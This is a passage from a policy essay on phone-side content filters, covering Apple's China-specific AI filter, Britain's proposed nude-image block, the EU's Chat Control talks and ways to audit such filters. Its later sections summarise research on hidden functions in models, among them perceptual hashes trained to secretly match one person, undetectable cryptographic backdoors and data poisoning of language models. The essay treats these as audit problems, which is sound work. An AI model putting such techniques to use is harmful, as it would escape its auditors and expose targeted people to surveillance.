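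Some kind of filter on the phone is very likely, because the standard requires one and Apple's test code refers to one. The code also supports the reports that the filter has a local supplier and that its rules change automatically. Alibaba is the obvious candidate for supplier, but the evidence for its role in the filter still comes from unnamed sources. So does the evidence that answers are secretly altered and that the government has a way to request changes. The code doesn't show who would receive the aggregate data. If officials received counts of how often phones blocked each category, they could learn what people were asking about without seeing anyone's requests.

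### Apple's promise and its access to the market

Apple's 2021 promise to refuse government requests to expand its list of abuse images does not literally cover the Chinese rules, which concern what an AI model produces. Such a promise also offers little protection against an approval system. A government that wants to change a filter already in use has to make a demand, which the company can refuse and publicise. Under an approval system, the company has to apply to the government and cannot launch if it rejects the conditions, so officials never need to make a request that the company could refuse.

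Apple had strong reasons to accept China's conditions. According to MacRumors, China was Apple's largest market outside the United States, but Apple's sales there were falling in early 2025 and local rivals were gaining customers, partly because of their AI. Apple also depends on Chinese factories, so the government has more leverage over it than over a company that only sells there. Yet Quartz (2026) reported that Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2026, before Apple Intelligence was available there. Apple could apparently have survived in China for a while longer without the feature, so its decision looks more like a commercial choice than a necessity.

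Companies can refuse such terms. Google pulled out of China after the government forced it to censor search results. But if Apple had refused, its customers would still have had no unfiltered assistant. They could have bought a Huawei or Oppo phone, whose AI went through the same registration, or kept an iPhone without the new features. Apple's version may even give them more privacy if it keeps requests on the phone. The stronger objection to Apple's decision is that it helps make the state's categories a normal part of phone software.

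### How far regional versions contain the rules

Apple can reply that a regional version confines the Chinese rules to China, and the evidence so far mostly supports this. According to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026), the Qwen feature is for people who buy a compatible iPhone in China, or whose device location and Apple account are both set to China. Apple uses different models in other countries, so any refusals trained into Qwen do not affect customers there.

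The Chinese feature's reach does not exactly match China's borders, though. By Xinhua's description, someone who buys an iPhone in Shanghai would seem to keep the feature after moving to Berlin. A Parisian who moves to Shanghai could avoid it by keeping a French account. If the compulsory filter follows the same rule, it will apply to some people outside China.

The regional versions also share code. MacRumors' *Apple Seeds Fifth iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Betas to Developers* (2026) reported that Apple had offered the August test version to registered developers in general. Apple therefore seems to include at least some text for the Chinese mechanism in the operating system it distributes everywhere, and to have devices download the mechanism itself only where it is needed. The text alone cannot filter anything. But the arrangement lacks a protection offered by the single worldwide list in Apple's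 2021 plan. An entry added to that list for one government would have affected everybody, so people outside that country might have noticed it.

In March 2026, Apple Intelligence briefly appeared by accident on phones in mainland China, where it had not been approved. eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)* quoted the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who wrote that the feature had been ready for months and that Apple had since pulled it offline. The feature appeared to use Google's image search, which China blocks, according to City News Service, a Shanghai news site. Apple can evidently turn features on and off by region remotely, and can make mistakes when it does. A similar mistake could send the Chinese rules to phones abroad.

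Rules trained into a model are harder to contain because they go wherever the model goes. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Qwen. The testers set their accounts to New York and asked questions in Chinese, and all three chatbots still kept strictly to Beijing's official positions. Alibaba has released open versions of Qwen adapted for Apple's computers, so an app developer in any country can build one into a product, along with whatever refusals Alibaba trained into it.

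Chinese censorship can also affect models made by non-Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reported on a *Nature* study that found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Apple's regional versions neither cause nor prevent this.

Other governments may be more interested in the delivery system than in the Chinese rules. If the test code reflects the finished product, Apple will be able to send a separate filter to phones in one country and update it automatically. By Volokh's reasoning about costs, this would make similar requests from other countries easier to grant, including those with much better motives, such as Britain's deadline for Apple and Google to block nude images. The British government would still need a legal basis, which opponents could challenge in Parliament and in court. Parliament and the courts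 would limit what the government could add to the filter more than Apple's software would.

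## Britain and the EU: laws that require or limit device filters

The British government wants every phone and tablet in the country to block nude images unless the user has proved they are an adult. It announced the demand and first gave Apple and Google three months to comply voluntarily. EU institutions have argued since 2022 about a different kind of check, in which companies search private messages for child sexual abuse and report what they find. The British filter would report nothing, and the scanning EU law currently allows covers only messages companies can already read on their own servers, though critics have called both client-side scanning.

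### Britain's deadline and promised law

Ministers set the goal in December 2025, in an action plan on violence against women and girls. The culture secretary described it in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* (2026) as making Britain the first country where children could not take, share or view nudity online.

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to act, or the government would legislate, with fines for companies and possibly criminal liability for their executives. Apple had already turned on its nudity filter in Britain for people who had not confirmed their age. In the UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, officials objected that the filter did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services, so children could still take and save nude pictures.

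The government wanted a block across the whole device, including the camera, search and all apps. It would be on by default, and only an adult who passed an age check could turn it off. Companies would have to do this "without threatening privacy or collecting any data". The demand covered existing phones as well as new ones, so Apple and Google would have to deliver the filter through a software update.

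On 8 September, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, Nandy told the House of Commons that the companies had made "significant commitments" and progress on blocking nude pictures on children's devices instead of only blurring them. She said this did not match the scale of the crisis, and promised an act of Parliament. Apps that children use would also have to prevent them from seeing or sharing nudity. If the companies build the protections while ministers are still drafting the law, the government will reconsider whether it is needed.

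Nandy gave no date for a bill. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reported in September that the government had not decided which devices the law would cover. In mid-November, *Großbritannien* (Bergmann, 2026) still described the law only as announced by the government.

The announcements do not define a nude image, so it is unclear whether the filter would have to block a medical photograph, a painting or a picture of a mother breastfeeding. In June the government also wrote that devices should "simply block harmful content", which could mean far more than nudity, but the principles it published in September mention only nude images. If the June wording ended up in the law, ministers might be able to add categories without going back to Parliament.

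### The child-safety case

The strongest reason for a block is the way offenders obtain pictures. They befriend or threaten a child online, get the child to photograph or film themselves, and then use the picture to blackmail them for money or more pictures. The National Crime Agency, which leads British policing of serious and organised crime, said in June that abuse often escalates rapidly once an image exists. A camera that blocked the picture would stop the abuse before that point. A hash list cannot do this because it only matches known pictures, and this one would be new.

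According to the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026), IWF analysts confirmed abuse material in 311,610 reports in 2025. Of these, 266,397 (85 per cent) contained at least one "self-generated" picture or video, meaning one in which the child appears without an abuser physically present. The IWF uses the term reluctantly because it seems to blame children who have been groomed or coerced.

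The equivalent figure for 2024 was 91 per cent of reports, but Nandy wrongly told the Commons that 91 per cent of the images were self-generated. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published the next day, gives the figure correctly. The two measures differ greatly, because a report counts even if only one of its pictures is self-generated. In 2025 self-generated material made up 25 per cent of the individual images that the IWF confirmed as criminal (111,610) and 45 per cent of the videos (28,666).

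So a perfect block on every child's camera in the world could have prevented about a quarter of those images. A British law would cover only British devices, and because the IWF works internationally, these figures do not show how many of the children were in Britain. Such a block could still help many children. Analysts placed 25,092 of the self-generated images and videos in the most serious legal category, which can include rape and sadism.

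Blackmail is growing too. Report Remove, an IWF service where children can report sexual pictures of themselves, received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. In August 2026 the IWF said it had recorded more such reports in six months than in all of 2025. Some of this growth may come from more children learning that the service exists, but that probably doesn't explain all of it.

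The government also wants to keep children away from pornography, which it says the average child has seen by age 13. This requires a much broader filter. Checking the camera and outgoing pictures would deal with much of the coercion that the police describe, but a filter against pornography has to examine everything a child's phone displays.

Supporters of the plan also have aims that conflict. Lynn Perry, chief executive of the children's charity Barnardo's, asked for strong reporting and safeguarding mechanisms so that children who share images get support rather than punishment. But if no data leaves the phone, the block can't alert anyone who could help. A girl whose phone blocks a picture may still be talking to the man who asked for it. The IWF and the National Crime Agency treat the block as one measure among several, and the agency also wants companies to stop offenders from finding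 and contacting children.

### Privacy objections and the companies' position

Lukasz Olejnik, who warned in 2024 about misuse of Google's scam detection, gave the British plan qualified support. "Client-side scanning is the least evil approach," he told the *Guardian*, in remarks quoted by The Next Web. He added that it puts in place infrastructure for scanning message content. Big Brother Watch called child protection a noble goal but objected to digital ID checks and what it described as surveillance software.

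Apple and Google have not rejected the aim. Apple pointed to its existing nudity filter for children and said it had told officials about its plans to strengthen it. Google said it was pleased with the progress and stressed privacy and access to information. According to the *Telegraph*, the companies told ministers that holiday photographs and pictures sent to a doctor were among the harder cases.

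The government cites HarmBlock, a product of the British company SafeToNet, as evidence that device filters are feasible. HarmBlock blocks nude content and stops the camera from recording a nude child. SafeToNet's chairman said it works in real time and that no data enters or leaves it. A working product is good evidence that someone can build such a filter, but weaker evidence that the filter would work well across billions of ordinary pictures. SafeToNet also has a commercial interest in a law that requires such filters.

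The ban on collecting data, if the bill includes it, would address the objection that somebody else will learn what is in a child's pictures. It would not address Olejnik's worry about infrastructure, and the age check would still reduce adults' privacy.

### Lord Nash's amendment

There is already a draft of a stricter law. Lord Nash, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, proposed it as Amendment 239A to the Crime and Policing Bill, and Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduces the text. It has six subsections:

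1. Within 12 months of the act passing, the Secretary of State must bring in regulations that bind the manufacturers, importers and distributors of the devices.
2. Every device supplied for use in the UK must have "tamper-proof system software" that is highly effective at preventing people from recording, transmitting or viewing CSAM on it. This includes livestreams.
3. The authorities would enforce the rule like a security requirement under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022.
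4. The regulations must let the Secretary of State add other types of device later. They must also ensure that the software "does not, and cannot be used to" collect or transmit data outside the device, or identify the user.
5. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.
6. The devices are smartphones and tablets that can connect to the internet or a network. CSAM includes indecent photographs of children, computer-made images that look like photographs, and other images of children that criminal law already prohibits.

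Nash's text does not mention the user's age, so the filter would run on every adult's phone as well as every child's, and no adult could turn it off. In one respect it would be better for privacy than the government's plan, because it would need no age check and subsection 4 would forbid the software from finding out who is using the phone.

The category is narrower than nudity and has a legal definition. Ministers could add laptops or cameras to the list of devices, but under subsection 4 they could not add terrorism or piracy to the list of content unless Parliament changed the law. However, a classifier would have to apply the definition, which includes judging whether the person in a sexual picture is under 18. Nash accepted that software struggles to tell a 16- or 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. He suggested that the government might start with a lower age, because at least half of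 the children being abused are under 13.

The ban on sending data is the most useful part of the draft for anyone writing a similar law. Apple's 2021 promises about reporting were company policy, but under subsection 4, an update that added a reporting channel would break the law. The ban covers only what leaves the phone, so the phone could still receive new rules and models. One drawback is that the vendor could not collect crash reports or counts of mistakes from the filter, and would learn about errors mainly from complaints. The wording also seems to allow a log that stays on the phone, like the one China's standard requires.

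Nash added this protection late. His Amendment 93 to another bill, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, has almost the same text without the ban. The first version of Amendment 239 lacked it too. Either draft would have put tamper-proof software on every phone and left ministers free to permit reporting.

Nash told the Lords that he had invested in many technology companies and had introduced one to the officials studying the idea. He said the remaining difficulty was accuracy. The minister replied that the two sides wanted the same thing but the government needed more work on whether the technology was feasible. Nash withdrew the amendment without a vote on 2 March 2026, relying on that commitment.

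In November, Bergmann, citing the *Observer*, reported that Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips were leading a cross-party group that wants a compulsory CSAM filter on all phones and tablets, whatever the user's age. The filter would hide suspect pictures before they appear on screen and stop people from creating or livestreaming such material. It would cover AI-generated images, and phones already in use would get it in a compulsory update. Phillips was safeguarding minister until May, when she resigned and accused the government of hesitating over protections on devices. If the government does not adopt the proposal, Nash plans to attach it to a forthcoming national security bill. The group has not said how accurate the filter must be or what should happen after a false alarm.

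### Whether the adult filter is function creep

The November campaign revives an older and stricter proposal, though it looks like an extension of the children's filter to adults. By early March, three months before Starmer announced the government's demand, Nash had asked for a filter on everyone's phone. Koops reserved the term function creep for changes that people hardly notice. By that definition, this is an ordinary political campaign, because it is taking place in Parliament and the newspapers.

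Nash's filter could still be the second step of a slippery slope in Volokh's sense, because the government's plan for children would make it easier to build. A CSAM filter on adults' phones needs code that intercepts pictures in the camera and in every app before anyone sees them. The government's plan would oblige Apple and Google to build that code and install it on every phone in Britain. Nash's filter would then need a new classifier, and the government would have to end the exemption for verified adults. The classifier would be difficult to build, since judging age is harder than detecting nudity, but the companies could no longer object that their phones had no system for blocking pictures everywhere.

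Some influential people also want the filter extended to adults. In September Nandy thanked Phillips, the MP for Birmingham Yardley, for her part in the goal of protecting children from nudity. Phillips now wants a filter for everyone. However, ministers could cite a working children's filter as a reason to refuse anything broader, and the government had not adopted the adult proposal by mid-November. The children's plan probably makes the adult filter more likely, though perhaps not by much while ministers doubt that the technology works.

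The government's own plan has also grown, though by less. In June ministers asked Apple and Google to change their operating systems, and by September they also wanted to place duties on the makers of apps that children use. They announced this openly and it serves the plan's original purpose, so it is not function creep either.

### The EU's retreat from compulsory scanning

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a child sexual abuse regulation that opponents call "Chat Control". Under the proposal, authorities could issue detection orders requiring a service to search its users' messages and files for known and new abuse images and signs of grooming, and to report what it found. Pingen (2025), in *CSAM Regulation*, notes that the orders could extend to end-to-end encrypted services. In practice, that would have required client-side scanning.

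The European Parliament took a narrower position in 2023, under which each order would need a court's approval and could be used only as a last resort and for a limited time. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, took another two years to agree on a position. Denmark, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025, tried to revive compulsory scanning but gave up after strong opposition from several governments, including Germany's. On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed on a text without compulsory detection orders. The text would require services to assess and reduce the risk of abuse, and would permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily.

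Providers need a legal exemption to scan messages voluntarily because EU rules on the confidentiality of communications have covered messaging services since December 2020. A temporary exemption began in August 2021, and the EU later extended it to 3 April 2026. The Commission asked for two more years, but Parliament wanted to limit the exemption sharply, and talks with the Council failed. On 26 March, Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption expired on 3 April.

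The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note dated 22 June, then invited ambassadors to send the text back to Parliament for a second reading. The note acknowledged that this would be "without precedent" after such a rejection. The exemption was back by 23 July and now runs until 3 April 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Rejecting a text at second reading requires votes from more than half of all members, which is harder to reach than an ordinary majority. This is probably why critics say Parliament approved the text without a majority.

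This history partly supports both sides of the debate about slippery slopes. The Council dropped compulsory scanning, the most intrusive part of the plan, from its text after years of opposition. But an exemption that began as a stopgap in 2021 has survived a rejection by Parliament, and the Council wants to make it permanent.

### Encrypted messages and the December talks

The exemption in force does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the permanent law as well. The Council of the European Union described the compromise differently in its June note, which said that encrypted communications were within the regulation's scope but that the regulation would not weaken security measures or oblige companies to decrypt messages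 or create access to them.

The version that excludes encrypted services gives them no permission to scan, but under the version that says only that they have no duty to decrypt, a company might still choose to check pictures on the phone before encrypting them. This difference became more important on 1 December, when the French news service Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which now chairs the Council. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning.

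Negotiators are further apart on unencrypted messages. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval. Anoni.net's Chinese-language version, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, in which at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, or allow only known images. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. The French representative presented excluding encrypted messages from scanning as a concession to Parliament, which suggests that France might want something in return.

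Supporters of broad scanning argue that the current legal uncertainty protects offenders. The Commission's representative said that some companies do not scan at scale across the EU because they are unsure of the law. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do scan. The Spanish representative said that a Spanish organisation had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok.

The sixth round of three-way talks, on 29 September, ended without agreement on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). In *Chat Control 2*, an activist's account of the Council's papers, Alexandersson (2026) explains that this was partly because the Council's chair had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted searches and the governments disagreed about whether orders should name specific users. By late November, the Council was apparently considering going around Parliament's negotiators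 (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

EU ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Reuter, writing that afternoon, did not report the outcome and thought it far from certain that the talks would end on 8 December as planned. One idea under discussion would combine voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adding measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted searches. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption still applies until April 2028.

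By 1 December, before the meeting, 594 researchers from 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which backed Parliament's position. They warned that widely used perceptual hashes are easier to evade and attack than their makers claimed, so an attacker could generate false accusations against large numbers of people. They saw no prospect of a reliable detector for new images or grooming, and compared client-side scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and forwards the footage to the police.

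That comparison and the warning about false accusations apply to a scanner that reports what it finds, but not to Britain's filter, which would forward nothing. Two of the scientists' other objections apply to both. They expected function creep, in which less democratic governments would use the same system to detect memes that mock them, and a government could block a meme as easily as report it. They also wrote that sexting is a normal phase of development for teenagers, who would feel watched. A block would affect those teenagers more directly than a scanner, because it would stop them from taking the picture. British ministers would answer that this is the purpose of the law, and that any such picture can end up with a blackmailer.

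### What the law decides and what companies decide

The table compares Britain's two proposals with the EU rules in force. The permanent EU regulation could still change in the talks.

| | Britain's announced plan | Nash's amendment | EU temporary exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must block | Must block | May scan |
| Content | Nude images, so far undefined | CSAM, as criminal law defines it | Online child sexual abuse |
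| People affected | Anyone who has not proved they are an adult | Everyone | Users of unencrypted services that choose to scan |
| Reports to others | None, according to the announcements | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Left to the company | The classifier, the threshold and probably the method of checking age | The classifier and threshold, if the result is "highly effective" | Whether to scan, and much of how |

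Britain would decide whether the filter is on and what it does after a match, which Apple and Google now decide. The companies would still decide which pictures count as nude. The demand that nude pictures be "impossible" for children pushes them towards a strict threshold, because missing a nude would break the rule, while blocking a holiday photograph might only lead to a complaint. A bill could balance this by penalising false alarms too, but ministers have not proposed that.

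The EU's permanent regulation would give the EU more control of the list. Under the Council's text, a new EU agency would keep a central database of verified material for detecting abuse and would pass reports to Europol and national police. For known images, this is closer than anything in the British plan to the common list Levy and Robinson wanted. Companies would still decide whether to scan. The negotiators have also provisionally agreed that users would not learn about a report for six months, so someone wrongly reported could do little about it in that time.

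The EU rules apply mainly to messaging and hosting services, while the British plan starts with the operating system. If the Irish proposal survives, encrypted messaging services might be allowed to scan voluntarily on European phones. By then, Apple and Google may have built a filter for Britain that can check pictures in every app. A messaging company would still need its own detector and a way to report matches, but it would find it harder to argue that checking pictures on the phone is impractical.

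## Auditing the rules on a phone

A law could specify what Apple's and Google's phone filters must block and ban them from sending data anywhere, but someone would still have to check that the filters complied. That check involves four questions, and a tool for answering one can be useless for the others.

| Question | Tools that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Does every phone run the same filter? | A transparency log of released software, or a published root hash for a list | What the filter looks for |
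| What do its rules say? | Published word lists, written policies and category definitions | Rules that exist only in a model's weights |
| What does it catch in practice? | Tests with sample content, and complaints from users | Rare rules that nobody thinks to test |
| Who asked for each change? | Laws, court judgments and a public register of requests | Secret orders and informal pressure |

Google has published good evidence about which software it releases for SafetyCore, its nudity-checking component for Android, but very little about why that software changes.

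### Google's transparency log

A transparency log is a public record of released software that its operator can add to but cannot secretly edit. Google keeps such logs for its Android software and links to them from its help page about SafetyCore. When Google releases a new version of an app, it adds an entry with a hash of the app's file, the type of hash, the app's package name and its version number. The hash is an ordinary cryptographic one, so any change to the file would change it.

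The entries form the bottom row of a Merkle tree. A computer hashes each entry, joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left child, right child).

It repeats this row by row until one value, the root hash, is left. Google signs the root hash and publishes it as a checkpoint.

To check a phone, someone copies the app's file to a computer, hashes it and builds the matching log entry. A program then fetches the neighbouring hashes it needs to recompute the root, which are called an inclusion proof. If the result equals the signed root, the file is in the log. The proof stays small even for a very large log. One of Google's app logs had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it in 2026. A tree of that size has 21 levels above the bottom row, so a proof needs about 21 hashes, or less than 700 bytes.

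A second calculation, the consistency proof, shows that a newer tree still contains the older one unchanged. For example, Google mistakenly added a test entry, number 39, to its log for system services and says it cannot delete it. Google says nobody could hide a malicious entry either, but this is true only if outsiders keep old checkpoints to compare with new ones. They also have to keep track of new logs, because by November 2026 Google had sealed two logs for system services and kept them online only for checking old versions.

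Google could also, in theory, show one person a different tree from the one everybody else sees. The usual protection is a network of witnesses, independent parties who record and countersign the checkpoints. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek, one of the people behind Google's announcement of the expanded logs, writes that the log is already "independently witnessed". But Google says it plans to join a public witness network, and for now it encourages outsiders to monitor the log themselves.

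Even so, the log is a serious obstacle to secretly targeting one person. Suppose a court orders Google to send a dissident a special version of SafetyCore. A valid signature would show only that Google had made the file. With the log, Google would have to either record the special version publicly or send a file that fails the check. *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extended the logs to Google's production Android apps released after 1 May 2026, and in it Google promised that any "one-off" version would be detectable.

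The log offers less protection against a special version for a whole country. Its entries have no field for the intended region, so Google could record two versions and send one only to phones in that country. The extra entry would be public but might not stand out, because a single app can consist of many files. Google's example app has a base file and ten others, and the number varies with the phone. A filter that downloads its word list or model separately could also change its rules without changing the file that the log covers.

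The log's main limitation is that nobody can tell from a hash what the software does. If Google retrained SafetyCore to detect a banned flag and sent the new version to everyone, every phone would pass the check. Few owners will run the check, because it requires a computer and developer tools. A handful of researchers can confirm for everyone that the ordinary release is in the log, but if a dissident's phone received a different version, only someone with access to that phone could discover it.

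Apple has a similar arrangement for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, Apple publishes the server software for security researchers and records it in a transparency log. The safety rules on the phone have been much harder to see because Apple encrypts them. davek called it "security theater" to log the cloud but not the device. That is too harsh, since the servers also handle private requests.

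### Apple's decrypted safety files

In 2025, an outsider published decrypted copies of safety files that Apple ships with Apple Intelligence. The files listed phrases that caused the software to reject a text, and patterns that could catch several forms of a word with one rule. Other entries replaced one piece of text with another. Different features had their own rules, so software that summarises messages could treat a word differently from software that helps people write them.

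For these lists, people could learn far more about the rules from the files than from Apple's public descriptions. Anyone could search for a politician's name or a religious term and see whether Apple had listed it. Because the rules are separate, a tester who finds that a phrase passes in one feature cannot assume it will pass in another.

The files did not include Apple's reasons for choosing each entry. An odd phrase might be a response to an embarrassing mistake, a concession to a government or an engineer's test. The files also covered only one layer of Apple's protections. The guardrail models and the main language model contain other rules in their weights, which remain unreadable even after decryption.

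The public could read these rules only because somebody outside Apple had the skill and patience to decrypt the files. This is a poor basis for regular audits because Apple can change the lists or the encryption in the next update, and readers cannot be sure that a published copy is complete or current. Apple also does not have to answer questions about rules it never meant to publish.

Meanwhile, app developers with ordinary problems have had to guess how they crossed a guardrail. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer asked Apple to explain this in its error messages. Encryption seems to have hidden the rules from developers like this one more reliably than from a determined outsider.

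### Why reading a classifier does not reveal its rules

A trained image classifier has no list of entries for an auditor to read. It receives a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels as 196,608 numbers. It multiplies them by its weights, adds the results, applies simple functions to the sums and repeats this through many layers to produce a score. Millions of weights may contribute to that score, and usually no single weight corresponds to skin, a flag or a face.

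The program around the classifier is easier to inspect than the classifier itself. An engineer can read SafetyCore's compiled code to find out which apps may call it and whether it sends the classifier's results anywhere. Examining every weight in the model, however, might not show the engineer whether it flags images of breastfeeding.

Having the weights is still useful, because the engineer can then run the model on as many pictures as needed. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) shows that outsiders can extract SafetyCore's model from a phone. But these tests show only which of the testers' chosen pictures the model catches, not what the rule is. Researchers can sometimes identify parts of a neural network that respond to a particular subject, but failing to find a part that detects flags would not prove that there isn't one.

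### A photo matcher that also recognised a face

A model that does its official job well can also mislead an auditor. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues trained a perceptual hashing model to find copies of known pictures and, secretly, new photographs of one chosen person.

In one threat model, the attacker supplies the hashing model, perhaps under a government mandate, and can add a few illegal-looking pictures to the list that phones check against. The attacker also receives the pictures that phones flag. Modern perceptual hashes often come from trained neural networks, so the attacker can influence which pictures count as similar.

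Jain and colleagues started with the design of a model that had won a Facebook competition for detecting copied images. They trained ten ordinary versions on a million pictures. They then trained ten dual-purpose versions, each with a different target person chosen at random from a large collection of face photographs. All twenty models learned to give similar hashes to edited copies of a picture. The dual-purpose models also learned to give similar hashes to different photographs of their target, while keeping the hashes of other people's faces apart.

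The table gives the median results for photographs the models had not seen in training.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall copy-detection score, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Share of copied pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of new photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Share of new photographs of other people matched to them | 1.1% | 0.5% |
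| Pictures wrongly matched to the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |

A test of copy detection alone would have found no meaningful difference between the ordinary and dual-purpose models. Testing random faces would not have exposed the second purpose either, because the dual-purpose models had not become general face recognisers. Their higher number of false matches, which might look suspicious, would not stand out among a full system's mistakes. With a list of a million pictures, the dual-purpose models wrongly flagged about 2,774 innocent pictures per million, compared with about 2,873 for the ordinary models.

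The hidden purpose works only when the list contains a hash close to those of the target's photographs. Jain and colleagues found that one such hash worked almost as well as a hundred. To get the hash onto an audited list, an attacker would slightly alter a genuine illegal picture until it had the required hash. The researchers demonstrated this with pictures of dogs instead of illegal ones. The altered pictures scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, so an auditor would see nothing unusual.

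This is a more powerful version of the trick Abelson and colleagues described in 2021, in which an altered abuse image matches one particular protest photograph. Here the altered image also matches future photographs of the target. The altered image would pass Levy and Robinson's proposed audit, because every picture behind the list would be illegal. The auditors would also need to examine the hashing model's training, or retrain the model themselves.

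The results varied widely between targets, and at the median only 48 per cent of the pictures matched to the target showed that person. That would still be useful to a police force willing to sort through the matches. In a filter that sends no reports, the same technique could block pictures of an opposition politician, but the police could not use it to find out who had them.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

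Jain and colleagues showed that ordinary tests could miss a hidden purpose. In a more theoretical paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical test can find one. They considered someone who pays another party to train a classifier and wants to know whether it has a backdoor, a hidden way to change its answers.

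The first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can easily verify. A dishonest trainer adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input, and the model changes its answer when one is present. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to discover the difference, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

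Someone with the weights might notice that extra check, so the second construction hides the backdoor in the random choices made during training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain training methods based on random features, this backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proof doesn't cover every image classifier a phone might use. They called their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability" for delegated training.

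The signature backdoor also differs from a secret ban on a flag because it reacts only to inputs that the key-holder has prepared. A supplier could use it to get its own pictures past a filter or to have a harmless picture blocked, but it would ignore a stranger's photograph of a march, which contains no valid signature. A hidden rule against the flag has to react to something that ordinary photographs contain, so testers could look for it by photographing flags themselves.

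A recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), narrows the danger in another way. It covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a hidden rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many of them can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

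Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the hidden rule depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker and the defender succeeded together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

This is reassuring if the threat is a dishonest annotator who mislabels some of Apple's training pictures. It is much less reassuring if the threat is Apple itself or a supplier chosen by a government, because whoever trains the model can also alter the weights or the randomness, and Kaneko's proof does not cover those methods. The defender also needs examples that trigger the rule and cannot get them from the weights alone. Later work by some of the cryptographers who wrote the 2022 paper shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, but the methods need the correct answers to follow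 a fairly simple mathematical pattern, which judgements about nudity seem unlikely to do.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a hidden rule affects a share p of ordinary pictures, and an auditor tests n pictures chosen at random. The chance that none of them triggers the rule is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

If a rule affects one picture in a million and an auditor tests 100,000, the chance of missing it is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. The auditor would need to test about three million pictures to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the rule at least once.

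One blocked picture might not be enough to reveal a rule. If the filter wrongly blocks one innocent picture in a thousand, the auditor will see about 100 false alarms among the 100,000 tests, and a single blocked picture of a flag would look like another false alarm.

Guessing what a filter targets helps an auditor far more than testing extra random pictures. If the filter catches 80 per cent of photographs of a particular flag, the chance that five of them all pass is 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. An auditor should therefore start with subjects somebody might want to suppress, such as banned symbols, protests and opposition politicians. It also helps to run the old and new versions of a filter on the same pictures after each update and look closely at those whose scores have changed. A transparency log shows when a new version exists.

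Users run a much larger test without meaning to. If a billion people each look at a thousand pictures, a rule that affects one picture in a million will act about a million times. If the rule blocks pictures, the complaints will probably cluster around the group it targets, but somebody has to collect and compare them to see the pattern.

### Checking a secret hash list

Outsiders cannot legally collect child sexual abuse material, so they cannot check a list of it or how much of it a filter finds. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) objected that NCMEC's internal process was not transparent either, and that the scanning that companies already did on their servers had the same faults.

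Cryptography can provide some of the missing checks. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed additions to systems like Apple's 2021 plan. Their protocols let the public verify three things:

- **Approval of the list.** Outside groups certify the set of hashes, and users can check that the system uses the set those groups approved.
- **Absence of a lawful picture.** The company proves that particular lawful content is not on the list, without revealing what is on it.
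- **Notice of mistakes.** A user whose picture produced a false match eventually finds out.

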